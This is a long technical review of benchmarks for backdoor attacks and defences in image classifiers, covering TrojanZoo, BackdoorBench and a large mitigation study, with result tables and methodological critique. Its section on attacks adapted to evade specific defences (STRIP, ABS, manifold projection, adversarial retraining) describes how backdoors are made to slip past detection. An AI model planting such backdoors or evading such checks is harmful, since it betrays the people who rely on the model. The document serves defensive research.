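Researchers who introduce a defence usually choose the attacks, triggers and networks used to test it. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang et al., 2020) was an early attempt to run many attacks and defences in one code base. The final version, published at the security conference EuroS&P in 2022, describes 8 attacks and 14 defences, compared with three of each in ART, an existing open library.

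Earlier results were hard to compare partly because most papers tested a defence on only a few attacks. Nobody knew, for example, whether STRIP worked against a newer attack called ABE. Test conditions also differed between papers. For example, the papers that introduced the attacks TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor used triggers of different shapes, sizes and transparencies, on different datasets and networks, so a higher success rate could come from the attack or from any of these choices. Most defence papers also assumed that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

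### Attacks, defences and data

Pang and colleagues assume that the victim downloads a trained model and adapts it, so the attacker controls the training. All eight attacks use a small trigger.

| Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| BadNets | stamps a fixed patch |
| TrojanNN | chooses the patch's colours to activate neurons that clean pictures rarely activate |
| Reflection (RB) | uses the reflection of another picture as the patch |
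| Targeted (TB) | puts the patch in a random position |
| Latent Backdoor (LB) | plants the backdoor in the network's features so that it survives adaptation |
| ESB | adds a separate module that recognises the trigger and overwrites the model's answer |
| ABE | trains the model to give triggered and clean pictures similar features |
| IMC | optimises the trigger and the model together |

Pang and several of the same colleagues had introduced IMC themselves, in another 2020 paper.

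The platform sorts the defences into four groups.

| Group | Defences | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|
| Input reformation | randomised smoothing, down-upsampling, manifold projection | alters every picture, or averages over altered copies, without checking for a trigger |
| Input filtering | STRIP, NEO, Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures | flags pictures that seem to contain a trigger |
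| Model sanitisation | Fine-Pruning, adversarial retraining | changes the model without checking for a backdoor |
| Model inspection | Neural Cleanse, TABOR, DeepInspect, NeuronInspect, ABS | checks the model for a backdoor; all but NeuronInspect also reconstruct the trigger |

The paper has results for only 12 of the 14 defences, with none for Activation Clustering or Spectral Signatures. It tests Neural Cleanse only as a detector, not as a repair method.

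The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, a 10-class subset of ImageNet, and a 20-class subset of the face dataset VGGFace2. The networks are ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG13. For each attack and setting, Pang and colleagues built ten backdoored models and tested each on 100 pairs of clean and triggered images. Most of the defence results come from CIFAR-10. The TrojanZoo code is public and includes scripts for reproducing the results.

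### The added measures

TrojanZoo has six measures for attacks and ten for defences. They include attack success rate (ASR), clean accuracy, the model's confidence in its answers, the trade-off between ASR and clean accuracy as the attacker varies the share of triggered training pictures, and the running time of each defence. For filters, the platform records how many triggered pictures they catch and how many clean ones they wrongly flag. For model inspection, it records how far the target class stands out from the others and how closely the reconstructed trigger matches the real one.

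None of the measures is recovery accuracy, so the results do not show whether a defence restores the right answers.

The neuron separation ratio bears on the idea behind pruning, that a backdoor uses different neurons from the normal task. It compares the most active neurons in the second-to-last layer on clean pictures (C) and on triggered ones (T):

separation = 1 − (number of neurons in both C and T) / (number in either)

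The ratio was 0.03 for a model without a backdoor and between 0.54 and 0.65 for the backdoored ones. Pang and colleagues conclude that separation is a sign of an effective attack. But if C and T are the same size, a ratio of 0.60 means that they share 57% of their neurons, so the backdoor and the normal task overlapped considerably in this layer.

### Attack success and accuracy after the defence

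The table shows the ASR remaining on CIFAR-10, calculated from the reductions reported in the paper. The last row gives the range of changes in clean accuracy across the eight attacks, in percentage points.

| Attack | No defence | Smoothing | Down-upsampling | Manifold projection | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 87.3% | 10.4% | 10.1% |
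| TrojanNN | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 62.5% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| RB | 99.8% | 99.8% | 94.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| TB | 96.7% | 96.4% | 28.9% | 85.7% | 58.7% | 10.5% |
| LB | 100% | 100% | 95.9% | 57.4% | 72.4% | 9.9% |
| ESB | 100% | 10.9% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ABE | 95.3% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| IMC | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 73.1% | 10.3% |
| Clean accuracy | – | −0.6 to −0.3 | −4.9 to −4.0 | −11.9 to −10.8 | −0.4 to +0.3 | −11.4 to −10.4 |

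Adversarial retraining, which applies adversarial training to the finished model, left an ASR of about 10% for seven attacks. Pang and colleagues do not mention excluding pictures of the target class from the ASR, so 10% probably means that the method removed almost all of the backdoor. But it lowered clean accuracy by about 11 percentage points and took 4.7 hours per model.

Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, did about as well against BadNets, RB and ABE. It took 35 minutes and hardly changed clean accuracy. It did badly against LB and IMC. Pang and colleagues attribute this to these attacks using all the neurons instead of a selected few. They do not discuss TB, for which Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 58.7%.

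The paper concludes that model sanitisation works but greatly lowers accuracy. This is true only of adversarial retraining, one of the two methods in the group.

Pang and colleagues also call manifold projection generally effective, but their own results contradict this. The method passes each picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, to try to remove the trigger. It lowered the ASR of BadNets, TB, ABE and IMC by only 5 to 16 percentage points, and it reduced accuracy as much as adversarial retraining did.

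Smoothing and down-upsampling did little against most attacks, but Pang and colleagues ran both at mild settings. Smoothing averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the picture, and the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01. Down-upsampling shrank each picture to 95% of its size before enlarging it again. The table shows that these settings were too weak, but not whether stronger ones would work without unacceptable drawbacks.

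Adapting a downloaded model to a new task can itself weaken a backdoor. In a separate test with faint triggers, retraining the whole model reduced the ASR of BadNets from 72.4% to 30.4% and that of RB from 79.2% to 12.4%, but LB still had an ASR of 95.3% and IMC 88.7%. Retraining only the final classifier had little effect on the ASR of any attack.

Pang and colleagues describe the running times of most defences as marginal. That is fair for STRIP, which took 0.18 seconds per picture, but NEO took 7.7 seconds and manifold projection took 24, both too slow to check a self-driving car's camera images in time.

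### What each defence assumes about the trigger

STRIP assumes that a trigger still works when the triggered picture is blended with a clean one. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean pictures by mistake, STRIP caught 99% of triggered pictures for IMC and 91% for LB, but between 7% and 34% for the other six attacks. The 7% for BadNets is barely better than the 5% that random flagging would catch. A plain patch apparently loses much of its effect at half strength, while LB and IMC produce triggers strong enough to dominate the blend. LB and IMC are also two of the attacks that Fine-Pruning handled worst, so an attack that gets past one defence can be easy for another to catch.

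NEO covers parts of the picture in turn and looks for a position where covering changes the model's answer. This assumes that the trigger is in one place, and a trigger spread over the whole picture would have no single position to cover. At the same false-alarm rate, NEO caught 64% of triggered pictures for ESB and between 23% and 36% for the other attacks. It did better with larger patches.

Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger and flags classes with an anomaly score above 2. The average score was between 2.12 and 3.08 for six attacks, 1.66 for IMC and 0.04 for ESB. ESB leaves the original network intact and puts the backdoor in an added module, which most of the inspection methods miss. But ESB was the easiest attack to disable. Its module responds only to a near-exact copy of the trigger, so even mild smoothing reduced its ASR to 10.9%.

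ABS looks for single neurons that strongly raise the model's output for one class. It scored above 2 for all seven attacks it could inspect, while DeepInspect and NeuronInspect stayed below 2 for every attack.

Pang and colleagues report a trade-off between detection and recovery, where recovery means reconstructing the trigger, not classifying triggered pictures correctly. ABS was the best detector, but Neural Cleanse and TABOR came closer to the real trigger in most cases. The real trigger covered nine pixels. For every attack except ESB, Neural Cleanse found triggers with a mask size between 2.6 and 8.6, and ABS found triggers with a mask size between 16.0 and 17.9.

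The evidence for this trade-off is weak, because the size of the ABS triggers is probably due to a setting. In the default configuration, the penalty on trigger size is 100 times higher above 16 than below it, so it does little to push the search below 16. The overlap scores also look unreliable. The paper reports 0.70 for ABS on RB, but a mask of size 17.6 needs at least 18 pixels, so its overlap score with a nine-pixel trigger can be at most 0.5.

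### Trigger size and transparency

Transparency affected the attacks much more than patch size did. A transparency of 0 means a solid patch, and 1 means an invisible one. At a transparency of 0.8 on CIFAR-10, enlarging the patch from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels raised the ASR of most attacks by less than ten percentage points, though RB's rose by more than 30. With a 3×3 patch, the ASR of most attacks fell sharply once transparency exceeded 0.6, but that of LB and IMC hardly changed.

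With a solid patch of a single pixel, BadNets had an ASR of 95.1% and six other attacks had between 77.7% and 100%. ESB cannot use a trigger this small. When the trigger was nine faint pixels, scattering them at random instead of putting them in a square raised the ASR of BadNets from 72.4% to 97.6%.

On the ImageNet subset, every attack had an ASR of at least 82.6% with solid 3×3 patches. With 7×7 patches at a transparency of 0.8, IMC had an ASR of 96.6% and the other attacks that could be run had 12% or less. Pang and colleagues attribute the need for stronger triggers to the complexity of the data, but image size may also matter. A 7×7 patch covers about 0.1% of a 224×224 image, compared with about 0.9% for a 3×3 patch on a CIFAR-10 image.

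A faint trigger may fail even without a defence, so a failed attack doesn't by itself show that a defence worked. For most attacks in the 7×7 test, a defence would have had almost nothing to remove.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Pang and colleagues also redesigned IMC to evade one defence from each group:

- **Manifold projection.** They trained their own autoencoder and optimised the attack on pictures that had passed through it.
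- **Adversarial retraining.** They used adversarial training while planting the backdoor, so that retraining would change the model less.
- **STRIP.** They trained the model to classify pictures with very transparent triggers correctly. The trigger then fails in a blend but still works at its normal strength.
- **ABS.** They added the objective that ABS uses in its search to the attack's training loss.

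The adapted attack did much better in all four cases. With a 6×6 trigger, it raised the ASR against manifold projection by 80 percentage points and lowered the share of triggered pictures that STRIP caught by more than 85 points. The attacker knew which defence to expect, so the test does not show how one attack would do against several defences at once.

Pang and colleagues reported a small test of that question in a December 2020 draft but left it out of the final version. ABS flagged all ten classes of a model backdoored with the attack adapted to STRIP. Training the model to ignore transparent triggers had apparently made the backdoor easier for ABS to find. The result suggests that combining defences helps, although ABS could not identify the real target class.

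The draft also reports a problem with unlearning, the retraining step of Neural Cleanse. After unlearning, Neural Cleanse found no backdoor, but for each of the ten classes ABS found a small trigger that worked more than 90% of the time. Before unlearning, ABS had found a trigger that small for only one class. This result comes from one detector and does not appear in the final paper, so it suggests a flaw in unlearning but does not establish one.

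### What later comparisons kept

Of the 12 defences with results, Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse and STRIP remain in use. Dunnett and colleagues include the first two among their mitigation methods, and Wu and colleagues implement all three in BackdoorBench. BackdoorBench omits the other nine but includes Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, which TrojanZoo implemented without reporting results.

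The attacks have dated more. TrojanZoo tested no triggers generated separately for each picture (as in SSBA and Input-Aware), no image warping (as in WaNet) and no smooth triggers that cover the whole picture (as in LF). Even Blended is missing, because TB uses only the randomly placed patch from the paper that introduced both attacks. According to Dunnett and colleagues, attackers came to prefer image-dependent triggers because defences succeeded at finding fixed ones.

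The comparison also leaves out clean-label attacks. This fits the paper's threat model, since an attacker who trains the model doesn't need to get poisoned pictures past someone checking the labels. The 2020 draft listed a clean-label attack and one with changing triggers as part of its library, but it tested the same eight attacks as the final version.

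## BackdoorBench and its 2025 extension

BackdoorBench, from Baoyuan Wu's group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, includes the kinds of attack that TrojanZoo left out, such as image-wide triggers and clean-label attacks. Wu and colleagues presented the first version at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 and published an extended version in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in August 2025.

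### Methods implemented and methods tested

Both versions use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, with poisoning ratios of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. The extension includes code for many more methods than it tests.

| | 2022 version | 2025 extension |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks implemented | 8 | 20 |
| Attacks tested | 8 | 12 |
| Defences implemented | 9 | 32 |
| Defences tested | 9 | 16 |
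| Networks | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large, DenseNet-161 | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19 with batch normalisation, ConvNeXt-tiny, ViT-B/16 |
| Tests reported | 8,000 | 11,492 |

The attacks in the 2022 benchmark are BadNets, Blended, SIG, LF, SSBA, Input-Aware, WaNet and LC. LC (label-consistent) is a clean-label attack that adds adversarial noise and a small patch to pictures of the target class. The defences are plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse, ANP, Spectral Signatures, ABL, Activation Clustering and DBD. Activation Clustering splits each class into two groups by the network's activations and discards the smaller group if it looks poisoned. DBD first learns features without the labels, which keeps poisoned pictures from clustering together. It then ignores the labels of suspicious pictures.

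The figure of 8,000 is the product of 8 attacks, 10 defence options (nine defences and no defence), 5 ratios, 5 networks and 4 datasets. It is a maximum, since some combinations are impossible. For example, a clean-label attack cannot poison 5% of CIFAR-100, where each class makes up only 1% of the data, and ANP needs batch normalisation layers, which the VGG-19 in the 2022 version lacks.

For the extension, the full grid would be 12 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 15,360 pairs of attack and defence, so the reported total is about three quarters of it. Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference, and in a 2024 preprint the sentence that should give the total leaves the number out. The same two obstacles could account for about half of the 3,868 missing pairs:

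- LC and SIG cannot reach 5% or 10% on CIFAR-100, or 1%, 5% or 10% on Tiny ImageNet. With 16 defences and four networks, that rules out 640 pairs.
- ANP and two other pruning methods, EP and BNP, use batch normalisation layers, which standard versions of ConvNeXt and ViT do not have. That would rule out 1,440 pairs, 60 of which are also in the first group.

Adding the last methods did not increase the number of tests. Wu and colleagues had already reported 11,492 pairs in a January 2024 preprint, when they had implemented 16 attacks and 27 defences. The reported results therefore probably do not cover the four attacks added since, which include Adap-Blend and BELT, both designed to evade defences. Some newer repair methods are also missing from the analysis. Wu and colleagues name 15 of the 16 tested defences when they compare poisoning ratios, and FT-SAM, NPD, SAU and RNP are not among them.

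### One protocol for every method

BackdoorBench's main strength is that it runs every method under the same conditions. Wu, Chen and colleagues list the settings for the 2022 tests in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*. Defences that need clean repair data get 5% of the training set, and each method keeps one group of settings throughout. Where a method's original paper recommended a value, they used it. Otherwise they searched for a value that roughly reproduced the published result, then kept it for all other datasets, networks and ratios.

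They give two reasons for not tuning each method separately. The search would take too much computing power, and it would make the comparison unrealistic, because a defender has no rule for finding the best values. The second reason is a good one, since a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR) and so cannot tune a defence to reduce it.

Fixed settings can still determine a result in advance. On CIFAR-10, a 5% poisoning ratio adds 2,500 relabelled pictures to a target class of 5,000. The listed setting for Spectral Signatures is the 85th percentile, so it removes the highest-scoring 15% of each class, or about 1,125 pictures from the target class. Even a perfect ranking would leave more than half of the poisoned pictures in the training set. These would make up about 3% of the set, and the Blended attack had an ASR of 94.88% with only 1% poisoned.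 The poor results for Spectral Signatures at 5% and 10% are therefore little evidence of how well it ranks pictures.

The benchmark provides a lot of clean repair data for small datasets. On CIFAR-10, defences get 2,500 labelled pictures from the same source as the training data, which someone who downloads a model may not have. Most of the 2022 results come from a single run with one random seed, which matters most at low poisoning ratios. In the extension, Wu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which pictures to poison, and at a 1% ratio the choice clearly affected the ASR.

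### Attack success and clean accuracy

In both versions, Wu and colleagues conclude that most defences weaken the backdoor without much loss of clean accuracy. They base this on plots for PreAct-ResNet18 at a 5% poisoning ratio. Most defended models in these plots have about the same clean accuracy as the undefended ones, which supports the conclusion about accuracy, but the 2022 figures for CIFAR-10 contradict the claim that most defences weaken the backdoor. The table gives averages over the eight attacks, calculated from the results in the supplement.

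| Defence | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy | Attacks reduced to an ASR below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.2% | 92.9% | – |
| Activation Clustering | 91.7% | 90.4% | 0 |
| Spectral Signatures | 90.4% | 91.9% | 0 |
| NAD | 78.6% | 92.7% | 1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.1% | 92.9% | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse | 59.5% | 92.0% | 3 |
| ABL | 48.2% | 68.5% | 4 |
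| DBD | 30.8% | 78.0% | 4 |
| ANP | 3.0% | 87.3% | 7 |

Six of the nine defences preserved clean accuracy but left most of the backdoors working. The other three did best against the attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 24 percentage points. ANP was clearly the best of the nine, but it lowered clean accuracy more than in its own paper, where Wu and Wang measured an average drop of 1.47 points. The extension also tested newer methods such as CLP and I-BAU, so its conclusion may be more accurate for those.

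The average for Neural Cleanse combines two very different outcomes. The defence reduced the ASR to below 4% for BadNets, LC and SSBA but had almost no effect on the other five attacks, as one would expect if its detector had missed them. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests with five random seeds, detection of the same attack succeeded with some seeds and failed with others. It is also unclear which repair they used, because the supplement describes pruning, but the settings include an unlearning ratio and the main paper groups Neural Cleanse with fine-tuning.

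Blended dates from 2017 and is one of the simplest attacks, but it was among the hardest to remove. In the 2022 tests on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning ratio, seven of the nine defences left it with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 98.78%. ANP reduced the ASR to 11.98%. ABL reduced it to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 93.67% to 65.78%. The extension reports a defence effectiveness rate (DER), which combines the drop in ASR with the loss of clean accuracy. Most defences had a low DER against Blended on all four datasets. Most had a high DER against BadNets, so beating BadNets alone is weak evidence that a new method works well.

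### Larger datasets and recovery of the true class

In the extension, most defences had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on the three other datasets. Wu and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should test defences on large datasets, but the result does not isolate the effect of size. Tiny ImageNet also has more classes, a different training schedule, and fewer clean repair pictures per class than CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. For BadNets, the team also used a larger trigger on it. In the 2022 tests, ABL worked well against every attack on Tiny ImageNet, so the decline was not universal.

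The supplement also has a small test on ImageNet-1K with 0.1% of the images poisoned. BadNets reached an ASR of 75.86% and Blended 98.59%, but Wu and colleagues tested no defences against them.

Recovery also varied by dataset. The share of triggered images classified as neither the attacker's target class nor their correct class (100% minus the sum of ASR and recovery accuracy) was smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. This share rose with the number of classes, which is 10, 43, 100 and 200 respectively. Wu and colleagues argue that the correct class is harder to recover when there are more classes.

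Much of this pattern may reflect how accurate the models were to begin with. PreAct-ResNet18 without a backdoor classifies 57.81% of Tiny ImageNet correctly. Even if a repair made the trigger harmless, the network would still misclassify about 42% of triggered pictures, compared with about 6% on CIFAR-10. GTSRB is an exception that supports Wu and colleagues, because the shortfall was larger there than on CIFAR-10 even though the network's accuracy was higher, at 98.11%. Dividing recovery accuracy by the original clean accuracy would have made the four datasets easier to compare.

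Poor recovery also occurs on datasets with few classes. With LC at a 10% poisoning ratio on CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning reduced the ASR from 99.92% to 0.44% and raised clean accuracy, which gives a DER of 0.997. But the repaired model classified only 13.32% of triggered pictures correctly and put about 86% in classes that were neither the true class nor the attacker's target. The robust improvement rate (RIR), which uses recovery accuracy in place of ASR, is 0.57 for this repair, close to the 0.5 for a model left unrepaired. Wu and colleagues nevertheless use DER, not RIR, in the extension's overview of the results.

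### Why more poison can make a backdoor easier to remove

Without a defence, the ASR rises as the attacker poisons more of the training data. Wu and colleagues found that after plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse, the ASR of many attacks first rises with the poisoning ratio and then drops sharply, so poisoning more data can make a backdoor easier to remove.

The rise occurs because some attacks barely plant a backdoor at a ratio of 0.1%. Before any defence, BadNets had an ASR of 1.23% on CIFAR-10 and SSBA had 1.62%. At a ratio of 5%, they had 88.74% and 94.91%, so a weak defence had much more to remove.

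Wu and colleagues explain the later drop by how well the model already fits the clean repair data:

1. At a 5% ratio, the backdoored model correctly classifies 99% of the clean repair data.
2. Fine-tuning therefore has few errors to correct, changes the weights only slightly and leaves the backdoor in place.
3. At a 10% ratio, the model fits clean pictures less well and classifies only 92% of the repair data correctly.
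4. Fine-tuning now has more to correct, so it changes the weights more and damages the backdoor.

To support the last step, they plotted the network's average activations on triggered pictures. Fine-tuning changed these activations much more at 10% than at 5%. The second step is also consistent with the tiny gradients that Zhu and colleagues found when they fine-tuned a model with a Blended backdoor.

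The third step is the weak point because the figures of 99% and 92% come from LC alone. LC can poison only the target class, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so at a 10% ratio the attacker alters every picture in that class and the model trains on no clean examples of it. A model that got every other class right and this one entirely wrong would score 90%, close to the 92% that Wu and colleagues measured. The lower figure probably reflects this missing class rather than a generally worse fit to clean pictures.

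This can be checked against the results for the other attacks. The table shows PreAct-ResNet18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images before fine-tuning and its ASR afterwards.

| Attack | Clean accuracy before, at 5% | Clean accuracy before, at 10% | ASR after, at 5% | ASR after, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC | 93.3% | 84.6% | 96.3% | 11.3% |
| SIG | 93.6% | 84.5% | 96.4% | 2.4% |
| Input-Aware | 91.5% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.7% |
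| LF | 93.4% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 78.4% |
| WaNet | 91.8% | 91.3% | 31.3% | 17.1% |
| SSBA | 93.3% | 92.9% | 87.5% | 74.8% |
| BadNets | 92.6% | 91.3% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Blended | 93.7% | 93.5% | 98.8% | 96.1% |

Clean accuracy drops by about nine percentage points for LC and SIG, the two clean-label attacks, and by no more than 1.3 points for the rest. Fine-tuning raises clean accuracy for LC and SIG to almost 91%, presumably because the repair data contains clean pictures of the target class, which the model had not been trained on. This explanation applies only when the attacker poisons a whole class.

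Input-Aware is the clearest counterexample. Its ASR after fine-tuning falls from 89.3% to 1.7%, while clean accuracy before fine-tuning hardly changes. Clean accuracy is measured on test images, and the fit to the repair data could have changed more, but Wu and colleagues report that fit only for LC. The explanation also doesn't suit Neural Cleanse, although they group it with fine-tuning. With Neural Cleanse, Input-Aware's ASR falls from 90.2%, exactly the undefended value, to 0.8%, which suggests that the defence missed the backdoor at 5% and detected it at 10%.

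Five random seeds gave nearly the same curves for most defences, so the drop is real, at least in this setting. Wu and colleagues were more confident about its cause in 2022 than in the extension, where they call their explanation one possible reason. They also suggest more generally that a higher poisoning ratio makes poisoned and clean pictures easier to tell apart. Min and colleagues similarly found that triggered pictures form a separate cluster at high ratios and mix with the target class at low ones.

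ABL is a clearer example of a defence that works better when more of the training data is poisoned. It sets aside the 500 training pictures with the lowest loss. When LC poisoned 5% of the training data, none of those 500 were poisoned, although picking at random would have caught about 25. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned, and the ASR after ABL fell from 99.37% to zero. Defences that filter the training data, such as Activation Clustering, mostly did worse as the ratio rose, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the larger number of poisoned pictures that the filters miss.

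Averaged over the eight attacks, plain fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 35% at a 10% poisoning ratio and 75% at 5%. A benchmark that uses only the 10% ratio will therefore make fine-tuning look better than it is. The attacker chooses the ratio, and a lower one also leaves fewer altered pictures to notice.

### Results by type of network

The low ASRs on EfficientNet-B3 are weak evidence that its design resists backdoors, because the network also learned the ordinary task badly. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, BadNets had an ASR of 9.51%, WaNet 7.93% and LC 1.61%. Wu and colleagues trained all the 2022 networks from scratch without the usual refinements, and EfficientNet-B3 reached only 64.69% accuracy on clean data, compared with 93.90% for PreAct-ResNet18.

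The best defence also depends on the network. At a 10% ratio, plain fine-tuning left Blended with an ASR of 96.11% on PreAct-ResNet18 but 12.27% on MobileNetV3-Large, so Blended's reputation for being hard to remove is partly due to researchers using PreAct-ResNet18 most. ANP, the best method on PreAct-ResNet18, left SIG's ASR unchanged at 99.71% on EfficientNet-B3. DBD failed on VGG-19, where clean accuracy was 10% for every attack, the same as random guessing.

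For vision transformers, the 2022 supplement reports a small test with six attacks and three defences. Wu and colleagues took a ViT-B/16 that others had trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the pictures poisoned. All six attacks worked, with ASRs between 92.60% and 99.84%. The defences did badly:

- **Plain fine-tuning** reduced the ASR to below 17% for five attacks, but clean accuracy for those fell to between 33% and 45%.
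- **Neural Cleanse** lowered the ASR about as much for five attacks, with similar damage to clean accuracy, and did nothing against SIG.
- **ABL** left five attacks with an ASR above 86% and ruined the model with the BadNets backdoor.

Wu and colleagues suggest that defences for convolutional networks may not suit transformers. However, the damage from fine-tuning is more likely due to the settings, because the team reused those from the convolutional networks. Fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of the model with the Blended backdoor from 96.47% to 41.36%, which ordinary training on correctly labelled pictures should not do. The test shows that the default settings fail on this transformer, but not whether the methods themselves do.

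The extension includes the same ViT among its four networks, but its analysis of network types covers only undefended attacks on the three convolutional ones. SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack generally had lower ASRs on VGG-19 than on PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-tiny. To find out why, Wu and colleagues gave each network an equal mix of clean and triggered pictures and recorded which ones activated each neuron most strongly. In each layer, they selected the neuron with the largest share of triggered pictures among its top activations. These shares followed the same pattern as the ASRs and were sometimes very low in all layers of VGG-19.

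VGG-19 is the only one of the three without shortcuts between layers, so they suggest that shortcuts may amplify a backdoor. They rightly call this preliminary, since the three networks differ in many other ways. The low shares could also make pruning less effective, because it works best when a few neurons respond mainly to the trigger.

### Sensitivity to settings

In the extension, Wu and colleagues varied one important setting of each defence and tested it against BadNets and Blended on CIFAR-10. The results of the pruning methods ANP, CLP and EP depended heavily on the setting, while those of ABL and I-BAU changed little. For NAD, too much weight on imitating the teacher lowered clean accuracy, and too little failed to remove the Blended backdoor.

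In the 2022 supplement, raising ANP's pruning threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 reduced the ASR of BadNets with its usual 3×3 patch from 8.09% to 0.07%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 86.93% to 70.27%. A defender can see the drop in accuracy but not the drop in ASR. In one test with Input-Aware, however, the same change raised the ASR from 2.40% to 8.61%.

The supplement also casts doubt on the stability of ABL. ABL's flooding value keeps the training loss from falling below a chosen level. With a BadNets trigger of a single pixel, a value of 0.9 gave an ASR of 0.03% and a clean accuracy of 83.66%. At 1.3, the model put every picture in the target class, so the ASR was 100% and clean accuracy 10%. On GTSRB with VGG-19, ABL failed in the same way at many of the values tested, including some at the low end of the range. The stability that Wu and colleagues report in the extension may therefore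 hold only for the two attacks and one network they used.

BackdoorBench has a public leaderboard, and its website provides the settings, trained models and scripts needed to reproduce the results. Other researchers have reused its code and many of its choices. Dunnett and colleagues ran their larger study of mitigation on a modified version of the code and kept its default attack settings. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026) still builds on the first version of BackdoorBench.

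## Sixteen mitigation methods in 122,236 experiments

BackdoorBench gives each repair method 5% of the training set, which is more clean data than many defenders have. Dunnett and colleagues adapted its code to test 16 mitigation methods with as few as two clean pictures per class. Their main conclusion is that most newer methods are not substantially better than two from 2018, Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning. They posted the study in November 2024 and revised it in January 2025. Their follow-up NeurIPS paper, *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025), still cites it as a preprint.

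### The 288 models and the missing runs

The study covers 288 attacked models, one for each combination of eight attacks, three datasets, four networks and three poisoning ratios (1%, 5% and 10%). The networks are PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19 with batch normalisation, EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3-Large. The attacks are BadNets, Blended, SIG, LF, SSBA, Input-Aware, BppAttack and WaNet. Dunnett and colleagues dropped a ninth attack, LIRA, because it did poorly in early tests.

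Each method repairs each model with 2, 10 and 100 clean pictures per class. The table shows how many pictures that is in total.

| Clean pictures | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per class | 20 | 86 | 400 |
| 10 per class | 100 | 430 | 2,000 |
| 100 per class | 1,000 | 4,300 | 20,000 |
| BackdoorBench (5% of the training set) | 2,500 | about 1,960 | 5,000 |

On CIFAR-10, even the largest amount is less than half of what BackdoorBench provides. On Tiny ImageNet, it is four times what BackdoorBench provides and a fifth of the training set.

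Every repair runs ten times with a different random choice of clean pictures. The full grid would therefore be 288 × 16 × 3 × 10 = 138,240 runs, or 16,004 more than the study reports. Two exclusions account for about half of the difference:

- Neural Cleanse ran only on CIFAR-10, because its running time grows with the number of classes. This removes 5,760 runs.
- The code for I-BAU does not work with MobileNet, which removes another 2,160.

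That leaves 130,320 experiments. CLP probably explains most of the remaining gap, because it uses no pictures, so nothing varies between repeats. Running it once per model would bring the total to 121,968, which is 268 below the reported figure. Dunnett and colleagues give no breakdown of their total.

The 16 methods are plain fine-tuning and 15 of the 18 methods in the group's survey. Dunnett and colleagues left out MESA and BAERASER because these need details of the attack that a defender rarely has. They write that they left out BCU because it assumes access to a different kind of dataset, and a fair test would need several such datasets and too much computing. This reason is weaker, because their survey describes BCU as working with any pictures of the right dimensions, so they could have given it the same clean pictures as the other methods.

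The ten repeats vary only the clean pictures, so they do not show how much the results depend on the random seed used to train the backdoored model. Dunnett and colleagues also do not explain how they made the 12 SIG models for Tiny ImageNet that they count among the 288. SIG is a clean-label attack, so it cannot reach even the 1% ratio on Tiny ImageNet, where each class is 0.5% of the data.

### Little progress since 2018

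The study reports its results as box plots, which show medians and spread but no exact values. Its three metrics, all of which are better when lower, are the attack success rate (ASR), the accuracy reduction ratio (ARR, the share of clean accuracy lost) and the recovery difference ratio (RDR, the shortfall in correct answers on triggered pictures).

None of the other pruning methods beat Fine-Pruning's medians, though ANP, BNP, CLP and NPD came close. AWM, RNP and MM-BD kept clean accuracy high but left most of the backdoor in place. The AWM and RNP papers, both published after ANP, reported better results than ANP, but ANP consistently did better than either method in these experiments.

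Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU beat plain fine-tuning. Both had a lower median ASR, a lower median RDR and less spread in ASR, but they lost more clean accuracy. NAD was about as good as plain fine-tuning, and PBE was almost as good. FST reduced ASR slightly but recovered fewer true labels, and I-BAU was worse on all three measures.

Dunnett and colleagues judge the pruning methods on all three medians, but are less strict with the fine-tuning methods FT-SAM and SAU, which they count as improvements despite the higher ARR. If a method had to be at least as good as its baseline on every measure, no fine-tuning method would have beaten its baseline either. Fine-Pruning is also a hard baseline for other pruning methods to beat, because it fine-tunes the model after pruning it and most of them do not.

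Dunnett and colleagues' follow-up does give numbers. It tests six of the 16 methods and a new one, IMS, on the same 288 combinations with the same amounts of clean data. IMS learns a pruning mask and its rough inverse. The mask should remove the backdoor, and the inverse should remove the normal task and keep the backdoor. IMS uses the inverse to search for changes that act like a trigger, then adjusts the mask until the model resists them. The table gives medians in percent for 2, 10 and 100 clean pictures per class.

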